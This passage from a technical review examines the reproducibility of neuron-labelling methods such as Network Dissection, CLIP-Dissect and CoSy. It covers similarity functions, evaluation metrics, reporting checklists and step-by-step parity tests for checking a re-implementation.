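"Grass" fits the images better, but the unit gets the label "dog" because "grass" also fits the images of many other units. If a user labels only a selection of units that mostly respond to animals, p(t) for "dog" might rise to 0.03. The ratio would then drop to 2, and the same unit would get the label "grass". A unit's label therefore depends on which other units the user includes. It also depends on words that are never chosen as labels, because the probabilities for each image must add up to 1 over the whole list.

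To measure how much the settings matter, the developers labelled the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Each unit there stands for one of the 1,000 classes, so the correct answer is known. With the class names as the word list, these shares of units got exactly the right name:

| Similarity function | ImageNet validation images | Broden images | CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
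| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 46.2% |

With the same network, word list and CLIP model, the result ranges from 5.7% to 95.0%. The word list also matters. On a scale where 1 means the chosen word and the class name have the same meaning, the average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with 20,000 common English words and 0.97 with the class names themselves.

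These figures are weaker evidence about hidden layers, where the correct labels are unknown. The developers chose the constants for WPMI because they worked best on this same final layer, so they may not be best elsewhere. For 500 randomly chosen units, evaluators considered the description a good match in 65.5% of cases.

When the method used CIFAR-100 images, which include no dogs, it still gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units. A label such as "beagle" is therefore not evidence that the unit responded to a beagle during the measurement.

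A report of a repeatable run has to specify the following:

- **The CLIP model.** CLIP comes in several sizes, each with its own weights. The developers suggest replacing it with better models as they appear, which may improve the labels but makes them harder to compare.
- **The word list**, as a file. "20,000 common English words" could describe many lists.
- **The similarity function and its constants.** WPMI uses the top 28 images and λ = 0.6, while SoftWPMI uses 100 images and λ = 1.
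- **The probe images**, including the split. The developers use the ImageNet validation set for some results and combine it with Broden for others.
- **The checkpoint, the layer and the set of units** to be labelled.

The method involves no deliberate randomness, so two runs should agree except for differences caused by rounding or by files left over from an earlier run.

### Labels written by a language model

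Other methods have a model write a description instead of picking a word from a list. Hernandez and colleagues proposed one of the first, MILAN, in 2022. They asked people to describe sets of images that strongly activate a unit, then trained a model to write such descriptions for new units. The label therefore depends on the units in the training data. *CLIP dissect* compares several versions of MILAN, and the one trained only on ImageNet networks described a bus unit in a Places365 network as "vehicles".

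Newer methods send the images, or descriptions of them, to a general-purpose language model. The model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely candidates. If it calls a unit "dog" with a probability of 0.7 and "puppy" with 0.3, two runs agree 58% of the time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most likely candidate, but rounding differences on the server can still change which candidate that is when two are nearly tied. A different first word may then lead to a different description.

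Free-text labels are also harder to count. A program that compares strings treats "dog", "dogs" and "a brown dog on grass" as three labels. The number of unique concepts therefore depends on how the labels are grouped, and using another language model to group them introduces the same problems again.

The most serious obstacle is access, because many of these models run only on a company's servers. If the company withdraws a model or changes the one behind a name, nobody can repeat the run, even if the researchers recorded their settings carefully. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem if the report identifies the exact file.

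Researchers who use a hosted model to label units should publish the full prompt, the images they sent, the model's version name, the date, the temperature and every raw answer. Others can then recount the labels, or test them on new images, after the model is no longer available. Collecting several answers per unit would also show how much of a disagreement with a later study comes from sampling alone.

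## Reproducibility standards and how to check a re-implementation

General standards for reproducible research have to fit every kind of paper, so they list broad items such as "hyperparameters" and "data preparation", and authors have to work out that these include a colour mean or a layer name. Benchmarks for unit labels are more specific, but their scores cover only the label and not the code that produced it. When two implementations disagree, the only way to find the cause is to compare their intermediate results.

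### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has authors attach a checklist to their papers. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, print it in full, with their answers, at the end of a paper on a new way to label units. It has 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Four of them matter most for dissection:

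- Question 4 asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, as far as this affects the main claims.
- Question 5 asks for access to code and data. Its guidelines call for the exact command and environment, and for instructions on obtaining the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data.
- Question 6 asks for the training and test details, including hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. The full details can be in an appendix or in the code.
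- Question 12 is mainly about licences, but its guidelines also tell authors to state which version of a dataset or model they used.

The guidelines don't require authors to release code, and they forbid rejecting a paper merely for lacking it, unless the code is the paper's central contribution. They do require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility".

A dissection paper could truthfully answer "yes" to all four questions and still leave gaps:

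| Choice | Closest question | What a "yes" would probably disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 5 | the steps, perhaps only in the code |
| Checkpoint | 12 | the version, if the authors think of weights as having versions |
| Layer | 6 | its name, but perhaps not whether the values come before or after the ReLU |
| Activation threshold | 6 | the share, but perhaps not whether it refers to grid cells or pixels |
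| Counting rule | 4 | possibly nothing, because no question mentions it |

Question 4's reference to the main claims leaves a loophole. Bau and colleagues' main claims were about rankings and rotations, and they believed the IoU cutoff didn't affect the rankings. Authors who believe this could honestly leave the cutoff out.

The 2017 code release contains every setting, but a reader can't tell from its scripts which counting rule produced the published chart.

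*LINE* itself is a useful test of the checklist. Zaigrajew and colleagues identify their ResNet-50 as TorchVision's IMAGENET1K_V1, give download links for the Places365 weights and name the layer, which is more than many papers do. Their list of borrowed code links to four repositories but doesn't specify which version of each they used. They answer "yes" to question 4 because their code, models and datasets are public. However, they warn in an appendix that a series of scores on their main benchmark may not be fully reproducible. The problem is in the benchmark's code rather than their own, but a reader who relied on the checklist would not learn about it.

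### Badges and reproducibility reports

The ACM awards papers separate badges for materials that are publicly available, materials that reviewers have examined, and results that other people have obtained again.

An availability badge would be weak evidence that a dissection count is correct. The original repository is public, yet its option for setting a different colour mean still doesn't work. A badge for a reproduced result is better evidence, because it means that an outsider ran the code and got the published number. But it wouldn't rule out a mislabelled layer. An outsider who runs the team's PyTorch wrapper on AlexNet will get the pooled output of "features" every time, and may still report it as conv5.

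Replication with independently written code would reveal more. To write the program, the second team must choose a layer, a threshold and a counting rule, so it soon finds out which of these the paper omits.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge invites researchers to repeat published work, and its organisers have used the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) to review the reports. This gives people a reason to write up a failed attempt, but it doesn't require the original authors to disclose anything. A failed attempt also doesn't show why it failed. Fletcher and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce most of the results for the training method LICO, end their abstract by calling for rigorous evaluation and transparent reporting. For dissection, the most useful part of a reproduction report would be the list of choices the team had to guess.

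### Scores that can't detect a bad label

Reproducing a score exactly is of limited use if the score doesn't distinguish good labels from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes 19 existing evaluations in one framework. Each evaluation uses a metric to compare two lists and produce a score. One list gives the unit's activation for every image, pixel or word, and the other records whether the label applies there. The evaluations differ in the metric, the source of the labels, the size of the pieces they compare and the probe dataset.

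The framework includes two tests for metrics. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the correct concept's labels to simulate a description that is too narrow, such as "beagle" for a unit that responds to all dogs. The Extra Labels Test simulates a description that is too broad, such as "animal". A good metric's score should drop in both tests.

An invented example shows how metrics can fail. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on exactly the 100 images that show dogs, out of 10,000, and 0 on the rest. The table gives five scores for the correct labels, for half of the labels, and for the correct labels plus 100 wrong ones:

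| Metric | Correct labels | Half removed | 100 wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of active images that carry the label | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision: share of labelled images on which the unit is active | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC: chance that a labelled image activates the unit more than an unlabelled one | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Difference between the mean activations on labelled and unlabelled images | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

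For AUC, a tie counts as half. The last two metrics barely change when labels are missing, because the 50 dog images that lost their label are few compared with the 9,900 other unlabelled images. For a rare concept, a label that is far too narrow can therefore score almost as well as the right one.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so an image that activates the unit but lacks the label counts as a miss and lowers recall. Some readers will expect the definitions of recall and precision to be swapped.

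Only five of the 18 metrics they examined passed both tests: IoU, the F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Passing the tests means IoU can distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad, but it doesn't justify a cutoff of 0.04.

The human check in the 2017 paper is worse because its raters saw only the regions where a unit was most active. Oikarinen and colleagues classify this as close to measuring recall. Fifteen pictures of dogs fit "animal" just as well as "dog", so the raters could not tell when a label was too broad.

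The framework also calls for choosing a label on one set of images and scoring it on another. Network Dissection uses Broden for both and labels each unit with the highest-scoring of 1,197 concepts, so the reported IoU is probably a little too high. A replication that aims to match the published counts has to use Broden for both too. A new study could choose labels on half of the images and report their IoU on the other half.

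### CoSy

IoU needs masks, and nobody has masks for every phrase that a language model might write. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solve this by generating pictures of the label:

1. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, produces 50 images for the label. For networks trained on ImageNet, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. The network under study processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, typically the validation images of its training dataset. The program averages each activation map, which leaves one number per image.
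3. The program compares the two sets of numbers.

If a is the unit's activation on one of n control images and b its activation on one of m generated images, the two scores are

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n · m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

MAD stands for mean activation difference. An AUC of 0.5 is what a random label should get.

The CoSy paper tests its scores on output units, where the correct label is the class name. Across four ImageNet networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct name and between 0.44 and 0.49 with a random one. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, but this test doesn't show whether it can distinguish closely related labels such as "dog" and "beagle". Neither AUC nor MAD passes both of the sanity checks above.

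CoSy can compare methods that use different vocabularies, without masks or human raters. In the CoSy paper's comparison on hidden units of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT searches labelled images for the class that a unit separates best from the rest, as measured by AUC, so this metric favours it.

Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to draw, and Kopf and colleagues think the image generator's trouble with them contributed to MILAN's low score. Network Dissection's texture labels could have the same problem, so a low CoSy score for "zigzagged" might reflect the generated pictures rather than the unit.

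CoSy scores also depend on the prompt used to generate the images. Close-up prompts produced the images most similar to ImageNet photographs, while a plain "photo of" worked better for Places365. A CoSy score reported without its prompt is therefore incomplete.

#### Repeating the CoSy results

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the benchmark again on several of the same architectures, which gives a rare look at how well its averages hold up. All figures are for the average-pooling layer:

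| Network | *CLIP dissect*, Kopf and colleagues | *CLIP dissect*, Zaigrajew and colleagues | INVERT, Kopf and colleagues | INVERT, Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

All six averages are lower the second time. The ranking of the two methods reverses on the Places365 ResNet-50, and *CLIP dissect* leads by 0.05 on the ResNet-18, where the two had tied. The teams sampled different numbers of units (50 and 100), but sampling chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops. For *CLIP dissect* on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the drop of 0.08 is nearly four times its standard error.

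The vocabulary is a better explanation. CoSy's comparison had added the ImageNet and Places365 class names to the methods' default word lists, which raised the methods' scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this and removed the added names. Both teams could describe their experiment as "CLIP dissect on CoSy", so a table listing only the method and benchmark would not show why their results differ.

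The same appendix reports that CoSy scores can depend on the order of evaluation. CoSy generates images from random noise, but it doesn't reset the random seed before each concept, and it skips concepts that already have images on disk. Suppose two people evaluate "dog" and then "bus", but one of them already has the dog images. Only the other person's run draws random numbers for "dog", so the two sets of bus images start from different noise and may produce different scores for the same label on the same unit.

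Zaigrajew and colleagues don't say how large the effect is, but there is an upper limit on how much the choice of images should usually matter. The AUC is the average, over the generated images, of the share of control images that each one beats. These shares lie between 0 and 1, so with 50 independent images the standard error of an AUC with a true value of A is at most

√(A · (1 − A) / 50)

For an AUC of 0.8, this gives 0.057, which is enough to reorder labels for a single unit. Over 50 units with independent errors, the average would vary by at most about 0.008. The order of evaluation therefore can't plausibly explain the gaps in the table.

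Kopf and colleagues tested ten random seeds, and the scores barely changed. But they used six output units with an average AUC of 0.998. At that AUC, the same formula gives a maximum error of only 0.006, so the test is weak evidence that scores would be as stable for a hidden unit with a mediocre label.

A program can compute the seed from the concept's name, so that "bus" always produces the same images on a given setup. *LINE* sets its seeds this way. Publishing the images would be safer, because a different graphics card or library version can change what a seed produces.

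#### Using the same generator twice

*LINE* has a language model propose concepts, generates pictures of them with Stable Diffusion XL, and keeps the concept whose pictures produce the highest average activation. CoSy measures something similar, using the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched their method to another generator, FLUX, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. On an evaluation without generated images, the two versions performed about equally. Some of the original advantage therefore came from using the same generator as the benchmark.

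That second evaluation uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well a label fits each photograph, and correlates the estimates with the unit's activations. It ranks the methods differently from AUC, so a claim that one labelling method beats another should include the metric. On the Places365 ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect, which captions image crops and has a language model summarise the captions, tied for the lowest AUC of four methods (0.84) but had the highest correlation (0.057, compared with 0.036 for *LINE*).

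### Ratings beyond the top images

Human raters can judge labels that are hard to depict in images, and they don't share an image generator's biases. Most human studies are limited because they show only the images that activate a unit most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also includes images with weaker activations. It has raters mark which images contain the concept and correlates their answers with the unit's response. Correlation is one of the five metrics that passed both sanity checks.

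The study covered five labelling methods and 100 random units in each of two networks, which makes 1,000 pairs of a unit and a label. With 90 images per pair and two raters per image, it needed 180,000 ratings, which cost 0.4 cents each, or $720 in total. A later version of the design uses 180 images and three raters, so anyone who cites the set-up should say which version they mean.

Correlations were lower with human ratings than with SigLIP's estimates, possibly because raters made mistakes, but the methods ranked in the same order. This supports using the cheaper automatic evaluation to rank methods, though the two kinds of score aren't interchangeable.

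*Beyond Top Activations* included only the five methods that performed best in an automatic comparison, and Network Dissection was not among them. The paper therefore offers a way to test dissection labels but no human score to compare them with. The test also can't help someone whose detector count is 20% too low, because raters judge labels after the program has assigned them.

### Locating a mismatch

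To find out why two implementations disagree, a researcher can compare them at eight points between the weight file and the count. The 2017 papers don't report intermediate values, so the researcher has to get reference values by re-running the original code on the same checkpoint. The tolerances below are based on rounding errors and the size of the faults that each test should catch, since no conference or journal prescribes any.

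| What to compare | Faults it can reveal | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checksum of the weight file | wrong checkpoint, damaged download | none |
| 2. ImageNet accuracy | swapped colours, wrong scale, training mode, serious conversion errors | 0.1 percentage points |
| 3. Input tensor for one image | decoder, resizing, colour order, mean, divisor | 0.00001, given the same decoded pixels |
| 4. Activations for that image | wrong layer, pooling, ReLU, stride | 1/10,000 of the layer's largest value |
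| 5. Share of activations above each threshold | 1% instead of 0.5%, pixels instead of grid cells | 0.4% to 0.6% for the original code, 0.5% for an exact sort |
| 6. Mask of one unit | anchors, interpolation | an IoU of at least 0.99 between the two masks |
| 7. IoU of every unit | wrong pairing, different labels, wrong images in the union | identical pixel counts from identical masks, otherwise 0.001 |
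| 8. Final count | cutoff, rounding, counting rule | none |

When comparing each step, the researcher should give both programs the same input. Otherwise, an error in the new program's input tensor will make every later comparison fail, and the researcher won't know whether the later steps are correct. To test the new thresholding code, for example, the researcher can run it on the activations saved from the original program.

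The tests don't have to run in order, and Test 4 is a good place to start. If both programs compute the same conv5 activations from the same Broden file, the checkpoint, preprocessing and layer are probably fine, and the thresholds are the next thing to check.

#### From the weights to the activations

A converted network can't pass the checksum test, because the new file has a different format. The weights should still be identical once the researcher has undone any reordering, since conversion ought to copy them. Saving the same weights again can also change the checksum, so after a mismatch the researcher should compare the weights themselves before concluding that the checkpoint is wrong.

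Test 2 requires the image transform used for the published accuracy, including its crop. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points equals 50 images. Wang and colleagues found that inconsistent decoding or resizing can lower accuracy by 1% to 5%, which this test would clearly detect. It would also show if someone loaded the wrong one of TorchVision's two ResNet-50 checkpoints, whose accuracies differ by 4.7 points. But some errors correct as many predictions as they spoil, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Comparing the predicted class for each image would catch these. The test also doesn't cover the separate code that preprocesses Broden.

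The pattern of differences in the input tensor often reveals the fault. Dividing by 57.12 turns one brightness level into about 0.0175, so scattered differences of one or two times that amount suggest a problem with the decoder. A constant difference within each channel suggests an error in the mean, and values 57 times too large suggest that the division was skipped. The test image should have strong colours, because a grey one would hide a swap of red and blue, and it should look different when mirrored or rotated.

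For test 4, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic should change values by roughly one part in 100,000, and the tolerance is ten times that. The tolerance would have to be much looser for 16-bit arithmetic, so it is better to run the test in 32-bit. If the activations clearly differ depending on whether the image is processed alone or in a batch of 64, the network is probably still in training mode.

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis written at Harvard Medical School for EPFL in Lausanne, gives a good example of such a check. He wanted to know how much CLIP's description of an image changes when he switches off or doubles one unit. To do this, he had to rebuild the last part of the network outside its usual software, and any error in the rebuilt part would have looked like an effect of the unit. So he first ran it without changing the unit and compared the output with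 the original network's on at least 1,000 images. His criteria were:

- a difference of at most 0.000001 in any output value
- a correlation of at least 0.9999
- a change of at most 0.0000001 in any unit other than the one he meant to alter
- identical results from two runs with the same seed

The same procedure works for dissection, but the tolerance for activations should be relative. Bocini's absolute limit of 0.000001 suits small output values. The VGG-16 "bus" unit that Gale and colleagues tested has an average activation of 157.6 on buses, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.000015 apart, so two implementations could meet the limit there only by producing identical values.

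A high correlation isn't enough by itself either, because the correlation is exactly 1 even if one program's activations are all 57 times too large. The thesis rules this out by requiring both criteria. It also excludes images that fail the check from the measurement of the unit's effect. That is reasonable for its purpose, but someone hunting for a fault should look at those images first.

#### From the thresholds to the count

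The original program only estimates its thresholds, so comparing the threshold values directly would flag harmless differences. It is easier to count how many of each unit's saved activations exceed its threshold. For AlexNet's conv5, the count should be about 43,000 to 64,000, which is 0.4% to 0.6% of a unit's values. A setting of 1% gives about 107,000, well above this range. Units that are positive at fewer than 0.5% of positions will fall below the range, and the researcher can leave them out.

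The mask test needs images with active patches in the middle and near every edge. If the new mask is off by the same distance everywhere, as with a generic resize of ResNet's last layer, the anchors probably don't account for the network's padding. If it matches in the middle but drifts towards the edges, the anchors are probably spaced differently, for example because of the aligned-corners convention. Patches of a different size in the same place suggest another interpolation method. Requiring an IoU of 0.99 is strict, because a shift of half a pixel in both directions reduces the IoU of two squares 64 pixels wide to 0.97. Someone who has knowingly replaced the enlargement method could accept 0.97 for VGG-16.

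For test 7, it pays to compare the three pixel counts behind each IoU and not only the ratio:

- If the concept's pixels differ, the two programs have different labels, perhaps because one used a rebuilt Broden.
- If the unit's active pixels differ although the masks agree, the programs include different images in the sums.
- If only the overlap differs, one program may pair masks with the wrong images, or may lose small overlaps.

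Two errors can cancel out in a ratio, but they rarely cancel out in all three counts.

If there is no re-run to compare with, the published report pages can serve as a rougher reference for the networks and layers they cover. They round scores to two decimals, so a correct re-implementation on the same checkpoint can differ from them by up to 0.005 from rounding alone. Agreement within this margin across hundreds of units would still be strong evidence that the re-implementation is correct, much stronger than a matching total.

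The last test requires an exact match because counting involves no rounding. The new counting code should produce the original count when run on the original file of per-unit scores. If it doesn't, the two programs use different rules.

In a full run, small differences from earlier steps can still push a few units across the cutoff. To see whether they explain a gap in the count, the researcher can recount the reference scores with cutoffs of 0.039 and 0.041. If every score is within 0.001 of the reference and no unit has changed its top label, the new count must lie between these two results, so a count outside that range means something else is wrong.

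Suppose a new program finds 60 unique objects in a ResNet where the original finds 75. The activations agree, so the weights and the preprocessing are fine. The thresholds also agree, but one unit's mask sits about 14 image pixels further down and to the right than in the original. The researcher replaces the enlargement function and repeats the count. If the count rises only to 70, there is a second fault, and the researcher still has tests 7 and 8 to run.

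#### Tests with known answers

Some checks don't need a reference. A researcher can run the program on four small images with hand-drawn masks, like the toy dataset at the start, and compare its IoU with the value worked out on paper. They can check the counting rule the same way, using a few made-up units with known labels.

Shuffling the label masks among the images is another simple control, and it should make almost all object detectors disappear. If many remain, they probably reflect something other than a match between units and objects, such as a mask that covers every pixel. It also helps to run the program twice on the same files before comparing it with anything else. These tests can't show that the new program matches the original, but they catch errors that would make such a comparison pointless.

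### What a paper should report

The following list is a synthesis of the choices that can change a dissection result. It is not an adopted standard, and no checklist or badge mentioned above requires it. For a count of unique detectors, a paper should give at least:

- the repository and the exact version of the code, with any changes to it
- the checksum of the weight file, and for a converted network, the source file and the conversion tool
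- the layer's name in the code, its number of units and grid size, and whether the values come before or after the ReLU, pooling and the end of a residual block
- the version and image size of Broden, or for another probe dataset, the list of images and the source of their labels
- the image decoder, any resizing or cropping, and the colour order, mean and divisor
- the method for enlarging activation maps, including the positions of the anchors
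- the share of values that counts as active, and whether it refers to grid cells or pixels
- the images that enter the union for each category
- the IoU cutoff and the counting rule, with the counts at 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05
- for every unit, the best label in each category, its IoU and the three pixel counts behind it
- the parity tests that the authors ran, with the tolerance and the largest difference they found

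A paper with free-text labels also needs to report the details of the labelling model. If it uses CoSy, it should report the image generator, prompt and seeds, and preferably publish the generated images.

The per-unit scores are the most valuable item. Even for the last layer of ResNet-152, they take up only 2,048 table rows, with six labels in each. From that table, a reader can recount the detectors at any cutoff and under either counting rule, list the near misses, and see which units changed between two implementations. A reader can't do any of this with only a published total of 75. Authors who use the original code only have to upload its results file.
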